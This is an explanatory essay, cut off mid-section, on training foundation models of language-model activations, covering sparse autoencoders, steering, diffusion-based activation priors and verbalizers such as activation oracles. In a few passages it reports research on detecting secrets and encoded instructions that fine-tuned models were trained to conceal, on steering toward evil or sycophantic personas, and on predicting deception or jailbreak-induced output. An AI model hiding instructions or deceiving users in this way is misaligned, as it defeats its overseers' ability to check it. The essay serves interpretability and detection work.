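# Should interpretability build pretrained foundation models of neural network activations?

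## What is being proposed, and what is the alternative?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers create a large language model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and they mostly cannot say how the result works. For about a decade, researchers have usually responded by breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The newer proposal is to have a second neural network do much of that work. Researchers collect a very large number of internal states from one model (the target model), train another model (a meta-model) on them, and use the meta-model to describe, predict or change what the target does.

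### Activations and the residual stream

Both approaches work with a language model's activations. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the lists change by addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that most later work uses. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. If x₀ is the token's starting vector and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the outputs of the first three layers, then the vector after layer three is x₃ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃. What one layer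 adds stays unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Layers can also copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold information about the beginning.

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, processes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which is about ten tokens long. The model has 32 layers, and after each one, every token has a vector of 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The line therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers (10 × 32 × 4,096). An activation is one of these vectors, such as the 4,096 numbers at "grab" after layer 15. If the model goes on to finish a couplet with a rhyme, the information it uses about verse, carrots and the sound of "grab it" has to be in these vectors, because later tokens have no other access to earlier ones.

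Any meaning in such a vector lies in directions, which are weighted combinations of all 4,096 entries. No single entry has a fixed meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behaviour.

### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic analysis tries to explain a network by its working parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and validating the description. If validation fails, the researcher returns to an earlier step. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, writes a rhyming couplet about a carrot. Lindsey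 and colleagues found that components for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those components and injected others at the line break, the second line ended differently. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. These results are evidence that the components at the line break influence the ending, which their activity alone would not have shown.

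The hard part is choosing the components. Individual neurons, the single units inside a layer, are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as the stream has dimensions.

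Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the crowding. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one common version, it computes a score for every direction in the dictionary, sets all but the k largest scores to zero, and adds up the remaining directions, weighted by their scores. If a is the original activation and a′ the rebuilt one, training minimises the squared distance ‖a − a′‖². Researchers call the directions features and label each by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The rebuilt activation always loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The method also assumes that concepts are directions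 that add together, which is true of only some concepts.

A probe instead starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Someone labels a set of activations, for example by whether the text is in French, and fits a simple classifier to them, usually a weight for each entry of the activation vector plus a threshold. If the classifier does well on new text, the information is present in the activation, but the target model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes.

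In steering, a researcher adds a vector v, scaled by some strength α, to an activation a, so that it becomes a + αv, and observes the effect. One way to get v is to take the average activation over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe a simple case in which the prompt is just the word "good". Adding an "antonym" vector makes the model produce "bad", and adding a "Spanish" vector makes it produce "bueno". If α is too large, however, the result is an activation that no ordinary text would produce. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, show a steered Llama output that repeats "the determination of the method for the determination of the method". Avoiding this would require some knowledge of what realistic activations look like,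 which none of the tools above was designed to provide.

### A foundation model of activations

Serre and Pavlick define a foundation model as a network pretrained at scale on broad, varied data and then adapted to many tasks. The pretraining is usually self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers come from the data itself. Part of an input is hidden or corrupted, and the model learns to restore it. ChatGPT is built on a foundation model that learned by predicting the next token of text from the internet.

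The same method applied to activations would hide part of an activation, or part of the text around it, and train a model to predict the hidden part. Training data is plentiful because the target model produces a new vector at every layer for each token of text it processes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

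So far, the term "foundation model" describes the ambition better than it describes the existing models. They are trained on activations from a broad range of text, but from only a few networks. Luo and colleagues' main models each cover a single layer of a single Llama model, and the largest has 3.4 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one decoder to serve several target models, notes that most of its predecessors explain only their own activations. There is also no sharp line between these models and simpler tools. The LessWrong post *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* counts a linear probe as the simplest meta-model and an SAE as another. The newer models differ mostly in their size and in the number of different questions people can ask them.

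Two kinds of large meta-model now exist, and they do different jobs. Luo and colleagues modeled the distribution of activations, meaning which vectors are likely to occur in the target model. They mixed each of a billion real activations with random noise and trained a network to recover the original from the mixture, a technique also used in image generators. The network doesn't produce text. It can be used to make steered activations more realistic, and its internal units can serve as a set of features.

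A verbalizer is a language model retrained to accept an activation in place of a token and produce text about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) aims for a general-purpose verbalizer that answers any question in plain English about an activation, including questions very unlike those in its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, drop the question and train the verbalizer to write a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Luo and colleagues see verbalizers as complementing their own approach, which seems right. The two approaches also fail differently, since a poor verbalizer produces fluent but false English, while a poor model of the distribution produces unrealistic vectors, which a statistical comparison with real ones can expose.

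### The case for end-to-end training

Jacob Steinhardt, of UC Berkeley and the research laboratory Transluce, makes the most explicit argument for this programme. He has helped to build meta-models of both kinds. He calls the programme "scalable end-to-end interpretability" and contrasts it with two existing camps: pragmatic researchers, who judge interpretability by measurable safety tasks, and ambitious ones, who want to explain a network completely, from the bottom up. "End-to-end" means training one system directly on the final goal and letting training find the intermediate steps that people would otherwise design.

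The first step is to choose a task that no system could do well without learning something important about a network's internals. Candidates include predicting a model's behaviour from its activations, predicting what an intervention will change, and finding the neurons whose removal stops a described behaviour without affecting unrelated behaviour. Anyone can check the answers by running the network, so the training signal does not depend on human judgement about what makes a good explanation.

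The next step is to train on that task with a great deal of data. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), including Steinhardt, do this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. They cut passages of web text into three consecutive stretches of 16 tokens and run Llama on the first two. An encoder takes the layer-15 activations from the middle stretch and, for each token, keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned directions, which the paper calls concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, receives those concepts and learns to predict the third stretch. This training needs no human labels. The researchers then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married.

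The last step is to make what the system has learned readable by people. Huang and colleagues' design does this with a short list of concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor the list to a particular answer. The decoder never receives the activations, so anything it gets right about them must come from the list or a lucky guess. A person can then look up the active concepts behind an answer. In one example, Llama receives a hidden instruction saying that the user is a woman, the user asks about brain fog, and the decoder has to work out which gender Llama is assuming. One of the relevant concepts is labeled as female nouns and pronouns such as "her" and "she", which clearly fits the answer. In the matching example with a man, the labels mention the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so the link to gender is less direct.

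Steinhardt wants short lists because people can inspect them, whereas SAE researchers have often hoped that sparse features are the true units of a network's computation. In Steinhardt's view, another readable format, such as logical statements that relate one concept to another, might work better.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument holds only if scaling helps. It did for language models, and there is some early evidence that it does here. *Activation Oracles*, Anthropic's summary of the oracle work, reports that the oracles improve with more training data and more varied data. Huang and colleagues' results are more mixed. Their decoder's predictions improved steadily with data, but the interpretability scores of its concepts began to level off between 72 and 144 million tokens, and ordinary SAEs that could use 50 features at a time overtook them. Since language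 models train on trillions of tokens, the training objective is a more likely cause than a lack of useful data. SAEs trained to preserve the target model's output predictions, instead of its activations, also levelled off, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this objective may be too easy to satisfy. If so, more compute will not help without a better training task.

It also requires a task that can't be done well without real knowledge of the network. Huang and colleagues write of an assistant that succeeds at such a task that "its competence implies understanding". How far this holds depends heavily on the task. In their own pretraining, the decoder must predict the actual continuation of the web page, not what Llama would have written. (They tried matching Llama's predictions, and it worked slightly worse.) A decoder could do well by recovering from the activations roughly what the passage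 was about and then continuing it with its own skill at writing text. That would take genuine knowledge of what information the activations hold, but not of how Llama computed that information or whether Llama uses it. Choosing which neurons to remove looks much harder to fake in this way, since the answer is not in the text. But each of those training examples requires an experiment on the network, whereas web text takes almost no effort to obtain. So the premise is weakest for the task that is easiest to scale. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* concedes that oracles may similarly pick up only a superficial understanding that misses what the target is doing.

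Finally, people need a way to get true statements out of a meta-model, which might produce false sentences even if it contains accurate information about its target. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description of an activation can't be checked directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break in the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit several times, which agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues had found by other means in an earlier model. But it also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call this a confabulation. This one is easy to catch by checking the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning would not be easy to catch. The problem was still open in September 2026,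 when *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) made reducing such hallucinations its main aim.

Forcing everything through a readable list makes checking easier but can make the decoder less accurate. Huang and colleagues tested whether their decoder could recognise that a trick prompt was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. For one of the three types of trick, removing the list and feeding in the raw activations more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

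### Why neuroscience is the natural comparison

Neuroscientists have faced the same choice with the brain, which is harder to study than an artificial network. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that a decade of great advances in recording the brain has not produced a mechanistic theory linking neural activity to intelligent behaviour. Some neuroscientists have responded by training large models on the recordings. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that these models learn the statistics of neural activity from many animals and can partly generalise across individuals, brain regions and tasks. The same essay asks whether anyone will be able to understand them. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* compares pretrained AI models to the animals neuroscientists study, such as mice and fruit flies, because they too are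 complex systems that nobody built to test a theory about the brain.

Four kinds of recording supply most of the data:

- Spike recordings use electrodes in the brain to pick up the brief electrical pulses of individual neurons, with timing accurate to about a millisecond.
- Calcium imaging films neurons that carry a fluorescent marker, which brightens as calcium flows into a firing cell; it covers thousands of cells at once but blurs the timing.
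- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain, an indirect and slow sign of activity in blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which follow the summed activity of very large groups of neurons quickly but locate it poorly.

All four give a partial and noisy view, and no laboratory can return a brain to exactly the same state and run it again. But anyone with Llama's weights can read every activation exactly, repeat the run as often as they like, and change any number along the way. A large model trained on brain recordings makes up for some of what the instruments miss. Activation data is already complete, so a large model trained on it is worth building only if it makes that data easier to understand or use.

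## What can a generative model of activations do?

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Luo and colleagues built one that produces activations and called it the Generative Latent Prior (GLP). "Latent" refers to the hidden states inside the target model, and "prior" to an expectation about which of those states are likely. The researchers tested GLP on repairing steered activations and on isolating concepts in single units.

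Each GLP was trained on a billion activations, collected from one middle layer of either Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.2-1B as the model processed web text. The smaller model has about a billion parameters, and each of its activations consists of 2,048 numbers.

### Training by removing noise

The training method is a version of diffusion called flow matching. Each training example starts with a real activation z₀, rescaled so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 across the data, and a vector ε of random noise of the same length. The training program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

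z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, with constant velocity u = ε − z₀. The network receives only z_t and t, and has to predict u. Its loss is the average squared difference between the predicted velocity û and the true one:

loss = average of ‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

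A network that predicts the velocity well can be run backwards to turn noise into an activation. Each step goes from t to a slightly smaller t′:

z_t′ = z_t + û(z_t, t) · (t′ − t)

If an entry's true value is 1.2, its noise is −0.4 and t = 0.5, then the mixture is 0.4 and the true velocity is −1.6. A single step to t′ = 0 gives 0.4 + (−1.6)(−0.5) = 1.2, the original value. In practice, many combinations of activation and noise produce the same mixture, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average over all of them. A single step from pure noise therefore lands near the average activation, which may not look like any real one. Smaller steps avoid this because the network makes a new prediction from a slightly cleaner mixture each time. Luo and colleagues found that about 20 steps were enough for the samples to spread out as widely as real activations on a two-dimensional plot.

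The network is a simple stack of feedforward blocks in the style of Llama's, with the value of t scaling part of each block. It models each activation separately, so it has no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer move information between tokens. Luo and colleagues found that the blocks needed to be much wider than the activations, and they settled on twice the width. Their biggest GLP for Llama-3.2-1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as Llama-3.2-1B itself, even though it models only the seventh layer. Training still takes little compute, and the longest run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU.

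### How realistic are the activations?

Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and judge whether they make a plausible activation, so the evidence has to be statistical. Luo and colleagues' main measure is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means (μ) and covariances (Σ) of two sets of vectors:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Two finite samples of real activations also differ a little by chance, which sets a floor of 0.22 for Llama-3.2-1B. Activations that GLP generated from pure noise had scores ranging from 0.68 for the smallest GLP to 0.53 for the largest. Activations rebuilt by an SAE scored 1.99, even though the SAE started from real activations. But the SAE had only 0.1 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the smallest GLP.

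The result for Llama-3.1-8B is much less impressive. The floor was 2.60, the SAE scored 6.91, and a GLP with more than three times the SAE's parameters scored 5.93, so GLP closed less than a quarter of the SAE's gap to the floor. The measure is also fairly easy to do well on, because it compares only means and covariances. Random draws from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance should score close to the floor, despite lacking the finer structure that GLP is supposed to learn.

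Luo and colleagues describe their samples as "near-indistinguishable" from real activations. This is consistent with their plots of the two directions in which activations vary most, but the SAE's reconstructions look just as good on those plots.

A more practical test is to put a rebuilt activation back into Llama and measure how much worse Llama predicts the next token. GLP's rebuilt activations raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the SAE's. This means Llama gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average with GLP's version and about 18% less with the SAE's.

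This comparison favours GLP, because GLP starts from a half-noised copy of the activation (t = 0.5) and cleans it up in 20 steps, while an SAE has to rebuild the activation from a short list of features. The half-noised copy retains a lot of information. In the rescaled units, a typical Llama-3.1-8B activation has a length of about √4096 = 64, while the noise along any one direction has a typical size of 1. A large shift in a particular direction is therefore easy to recover, and only the fine detail is lost. The test shows that GLP can fill in missing detail without disturbing Llama much, which steering requires, but it doesn't show that GLP is a better summary of the activation.

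### What more compute buys

Luo and colleagues trained four sizes of GLP on Llama-3.2-1B and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

C is the training compute in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training activations. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because noise permanently destroys some information. For comparison, always predicting a velocity of zero would give a loss of about 2.

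At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the gap between the predicted loss and its floor, 435.1 × C^(−0.169), is about 0.27, so the predicted loss is 0.79. Halving the gap takes 2^(1/0.169), or about 60, times more compute. The gap would be 0.13 at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and 0.07 at 3.6 × 10²². The largest of the four models used about 2 × 10¹⁹. Since every run took less than six days on one GPU, the next halving would take less than a year on one GPU, which is very little for a big AI company. The halving after that would take around 55 GPU-years.

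A lower loss matters only if it makes the model more useful. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, scores for steering and for finding concepts both improved as the loss fell, with no sign of levelling off. This is better evidence for scaling than Huang and colleagues obtained for their concept decoder, whose concepts stopped becoming easier to interpret. But Luo and colleagues' evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and their steering scores cover only strong steering, where GLP helps most.

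The rate of improvement may also differ a lot between target models. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained GLPs on ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Their loss also fell smoothly with compute, but with an exponent of 0.056 instead of 0.169. If that fit held, halving the gap between the loss and its floor would take more than 200,000 times the compute. Hinjos and Urcelay warn against reading the fit as a law, since their runs covered only about one order of magnitude of compute and could not determine the floor precisely. Their work does confirm that the general method carries over to a very different kind of data.

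### Repairing a steered activation

Strong steering produces unnatural activations that researchers call "off-manifold" because they lie outside the manifold, the region that natural activations occupy. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering leaves this region in a strict sense, because with probability one, a randomly chosen steering vector produces an activation that no prompt could have produced. But the theorem concerns exact matches, and there are far more possible vectors than possible prompts, so nearly any edit would fail that standard, including a successful repair. The practical questions are how far a steered activation lies from natural ones and whether that distance does any harm.

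GLP's repair method adapts a technique for editing images. Someone who pastes a crude patch of colour into a photograph can blur the result with noise and have an image generator remove the noise, which turns the patch into something realistic. With activations, the steps are:

1. Add the steering vector to get a + αv, and rescale the result as in training.
2. Mix it with noise up to a chosen level, usually t = 0.5.
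3. Remove the noise with GLP in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and put the activation back into the target model.

Adding more noise lets GLP correct the activation more but preserves less of it. Ideally, the noise erases the unnatural details while the intended change is large enough to survive. Training doesn't guarantee this, because GLP learns only from noised natural activations, not steered ones.

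Luo and colleagues tested the repair on three kinds of steering vector: 500 random SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for positive or negative sentiment, and vectors for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). The persona test used the instruction-tuned version of Llama, although GLP was trained on activations from the base version. In each case they varied the steering strength and scored the text for how strongly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. With GLP, the text expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency.

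The sentiment examples show the kind of damage GLP repairs. With ordinary steering, Llama continued "as a young child," by repeatedly writing "I was a very good student". With GLP and stronger steering, it wrote about being fascinated by the story of a little girl. In another example, GLP changed a government's plan to build "a new 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000" into a plan for a 1,000 km railway line.

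But the repaired text can still be poor. In one example, the SAE feature was described as "phrases related to increases and changes in data or statistics", and the prompt asked what to do on a trip to Okinawa. The repaired answer was full of temperature differences, which fits the feature, but it suggested no activities and contradicted itself about the weather. The average fluency across this group of examples was 0.65 out of 2 with GLP and 0.56 without it. The evil persona examples on Luo and colleagues' project page ramble both with and without GLP, though they are more consistently evil with it.

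Hinjos and Urcelay's protein experiments are more informative about what the repair does, because the pair also measured the activations. They steered the smallest ESM-2 model towards or away from three chemical properties, such as hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water. At a moderate strength, ordinary steering produced almost no difference in hydrophobicity between proteins steered up and those steered down. With GLP, the difference was about 3.5 times the natural spread of the property. They also used GLP's own loss to measure how unusual an activation was. Steering at full strength raised the loss from 0.87 to 1.74, and one round of repair brought it back to 0.94.

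The improvement didn't carry through to the finished proteins. To produce a protein, Hinjos and Urcelay masked a tenth of the sequence, steered the activations at the masked positions, let the model fill in the gaps, and repeated this 30 times. When they fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, the activations from repaired runs were no more natural than those from unrepaired ones. The proteins were also less likely to fold into a stable shape, with or without GLP. They blame the repeated rewriting, since the folding scores fell just as much without steering. Language models that generate text one token at a time don't rewrite it, so they may not have this problem, but natural activations in the middle of a network still don't guarantee a natural output.

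A second finding, which probably matters more for language models, is that GLP made proteins more hydrophobic even with the steering strength set to zero, whether they started out low or high in that property. The repair moves activations towards whatever is common in the training data, and this can change the output too, so an experimenter who credits all of the change to the steering vector will be partly wrong. In Luo and colleagues' work, the same procedure raised Llama's loss by 0.051 on activations that needed no repair, but that figure doesn't show in which direction the text shifts. Future steering experiments should include a run with the repair on and the steering off.

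*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids unnatural activations in another way. It fits a curve to the activations for one set of concepts, such as the days of the week, and steers along it. In questions like "What is four days after Monday?", this moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line took them far off that path. The method needs a separate curve for each set of concepts. GLP is far more general, but it models only which activations are common, not which natural activation the researcher wanted.

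Another option is to build the target model to filter out unnatural changes. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so later layers can discard much of what steering adds by accident. On a test modelled on Luo and colleagues', this transformer reached a concept score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and lost fluency more slowly as steering grew stronger. Unlike GLP, this approach doesn't help with existing models.

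### Reading concepts from single units

GLP can also be used as a source of features. Luo and colleagues tested the units inside its feedforward blocks, which they call meta-neurons, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays baseball. For each task, they found the single unit that best separated the two answers and then scored it on new examples. The score is the AUC, the probability that the unit ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested a classifier that could use all the units at once.

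| Source of features | Llama-3.2-1B, best single unit | Llama-3.2-1B, all units | Llama-3.1-8B, best single unit | Llama-3.1-8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Residual stream | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama's own neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

GLP clearly wins in the single-unit columns, while SAEs do surprisingly badly, losing even to the target model's own neurons. The number of units to choose from doesn't explain GLP's lead over SAEs, since the GLP for Llama-3.1-8B has about 98,000 meta-neurons and the SAE has 131,000 features. GLP's advantage over the raw activations disappears when all units are available, as one should expect. GLP can make information about a concept easier to find, but it can't add any, because everything it computes comes from the activation plus random noise.

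Hinjos and Urcelay tested this explanation. In the smallest ESM-2 model, the best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of 110 biological concepts. But a classifier that combined 20 SAE features matched the meta-neuron on 94 of those 104. The SAE features also explained about three quarters of the variation in a typical winning meta-neuron. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that GLP mostly concentrates information that the SAE spreads over several features. That is still useful for monitoring a concept with one number, but it is weaker evidence that GLP has found structure that an SAE can't represent.

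A meta-neuron also comes without an explanation. Luo and colleagues found theirs by searching with labelled examples, so the researcher has to know which concept to look for, as with any probe. They then looked at the texts that activated each unit most to learn what it responds to, as researchers do with SAE features. For the baseball unit, which had an AUC of 0.99, all three top texts were about baseball. The best unit for detecting contradiction between two sentences had an AUC of only 0.74, and its top texts were an article disputing Henry Kissinger's view of the Vietnam War, a profile of the city of Surat, and a complaint about yellow pollen. All three contrast two points, which is related to contradiction but much broader. The project page also lists a unit for entailment, where one sentence follows from another. Its top texts are a page explaining a bean diet, a list of definitions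 about soil, and a description of a Ninja Turtles fan site. This unit may respond to explanatory web pages and have little to do with logic.

Meta-neurons are also harder to use for interventions than SAE features, which can serve directly as steering vectors. A meta-neuron is computed from a noisy input through several nonlinear layers, so no single vector corresponds to it. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest holding a meta-neuron at a chosen value while GLP removes the noise, but they leave this for future work. GLP also trains only on activations, without Llama's weights or outputs, so its meta-neurons describe which states occur but not how Llama uses them.

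### Adding context and instructions

Some of GLP's weaknesses arise because it receives only one token's activation at a time, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a researcher steers the activation at the line break in the carrot couplet and then repairs it with GLP, which has no access to the poem's first line. If the noise has obscured which rhyme Llama was preparing, GLP may fill in a different one, and the result will count as natural because it would be natural in some other text. For the same reason, GLP can't detect an activation that is common in general but out of place in its context.

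The restriction to one layer looks easier to remove. Luo and colleagues trained a version on all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. On the middle layer, its Fréchet distance was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a model specialised for that layer.

GLP also can't take instructions, so the steering vector has to come from elsewhere. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the generative model a written description such as "Be helpful", along with the layer and the token's position, and trains it to learn which activations are likely given that description. To steer, the model runs an activation part of the way back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired one. It can also classify text by rebuilding an activation once under the label "toxic" and once under "non-toxic", then picking the label that gives the smaller error.

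This worked well for simple requests. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, UniSteer scored 78 out of 100 for producing requested personality traits, while the best competing method scored 55. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, its lead over a plain steering vector was only about one point. When a prompt set ten requirements at once, steering with UniSteer raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B satisfied from 10% to only 13%. Shi and colleagues did not include GLP among their baselines, so these results don't show how much the descriptions add. The descriptions also limit the training data, because UniSteer needs activations paired with them. Its training set comes from about 270,000 labelled examples, while GLP can learn from any text, which is much of the appeal of the foundation-model approach.

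*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) instead uses as context the activations that Qwen3.5-9B computes while reading a prompt. Its models predict the average activation over the answer Qwen has yet to write. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. He and Jiralerspong therefore collected four answers to each of 500,000 prompts. Some of their models predict only the average result across answers, and others predict the whole range of results.

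With few prompts, a simple linear formula gave the best forecasts. With more prompts, it stopped improving and the neural networks overtook it. The networks were still improving at 500,000 prompts, which supports the case for training large models on a lot of activation data. The evidence for flow matching is weaker. He and Jiralerspong compared a flow model similar in design to GLP with a much simpler model that assumes the answers follow a bell curve around the forecast. The simpler model did slightly better on prompts like those in training, while the flow model did slightly better on two unfamiliar sets. Both overestimated the variation in the answers by 30% to 96%.

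The forecasts also helped predict whether an answer would show unwanted behaviour such as deception. A probe on the forecast of the average answer did better than a probe on the prompt's activations for all four groups of behaviour that He and Jiralerspong tested, though some gains were small. A developer could use such a forecast to get a warning before the model writes anything, with less compute than the usual method of generating many answers and checking each one.

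## How are models trained to describe activations in words?

Nobody knows what a given activation means, so a verbalizer cannot be trained on human-written descriptions the way an image-captioning model can. Every training method therefore needs a substitute for those descriptions, and the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put an instruction, such as "Talk like a pirate", before a user's message and recorded the target model's activations as it processed the text. Because they knew the instruction, they also knew the right answer to questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" They then fine-tuned a copy of the target model on 16,732 examples to answer such questions from the activations. Developers teach language models to answer questions about images in much the same way.

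In this setup, the verbalizer could learn just to read tokens back, because the activation at the word "pirate" contains that word. To discourage this, Pan and colleagues supplied only the activations from the user's message in some examples, not those from the instruction. Attention carries information from the instruction to later tokens, so the answer can still be there, but the verbalizer has to find it in the activations of words unrelated to pirates.

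Labels made this way describe the prompt, but the target model may have made little use of its contents. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA answers are hard to recover from the activations, in which case the training rewards guessing.

*Activation Oracles* keeps the question-and-answer format but makes the training much more varied. An oracle's prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first two question marks are placeholders for two activations. If h is the oracle's own residual-stream vector at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the target model's activation, the oracle continues with

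h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so one oracle can take activations from several layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- The LatentQA questions about instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions based on seven existing labelled datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
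- Prediction of up to 20 tokens that come just before or just after the ones the activations came from. The text itself supplies the answer, so this task can use any text.

Training takes little compute. The oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, took 10 GPU-hours to train, and the one for Llama-3.3-70B took 90.

The researchers mainly tested whether oracles could find things that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that weren't in its prompt. The oracles had been trained only on the original models, not on fine-tuned ones. In one test, 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%, for a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows encoded instructions and conceals them.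 On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is", a method that doesn't use activations.

The researchers also fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. An AI agent then used the oracle's answer to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. The average score was about 2 out of 5, which corresponds to naming the right subject but not recognizing that the advice was bad. An existing method scored the same, but the oracle was more convenient because the existing method had to be tuned for every model, with around 100 trial runs.

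A harder test used models fine-tuned to memorise facts about 100 fictional people. Given only the activations for "My name is Maria Silva", an oracle had to name her favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models scored over 80% when asked directly. This comparison is a little unfair, since a model may not retrieve Maria's favourite food until someone asks about it. But it suggests that asking the model is better unless there is reason to think it will hide the answer.

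The quality of an oracle's answers also depends on which activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it had the activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen's own answers to the same question scored lower than 2.10, even though Qwen had the full text.

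### Predicting text through a short list of concepts

Huang and colleagues train their decoder mostly without written questions, by having it continue web pages from its list of concepts. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the 32,768 concepts stopped appearing in any token's top 16. Huang and colleagues added a second loss that pushes unused concepts towards the activations they come closest to matching, which kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

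The fine-tuning stage does use questions, and its labels are closer to the target model's behaviour than LatentQA's. Each training dialogue contains a hint about the user, and Llama answers several questions that depend on what is hinted. The dataset includes only dialogues where all of Llama's answers fit the same assumption. So a label of "married" means Llama consistently treated the user as married, not merely that the prompt implied it.

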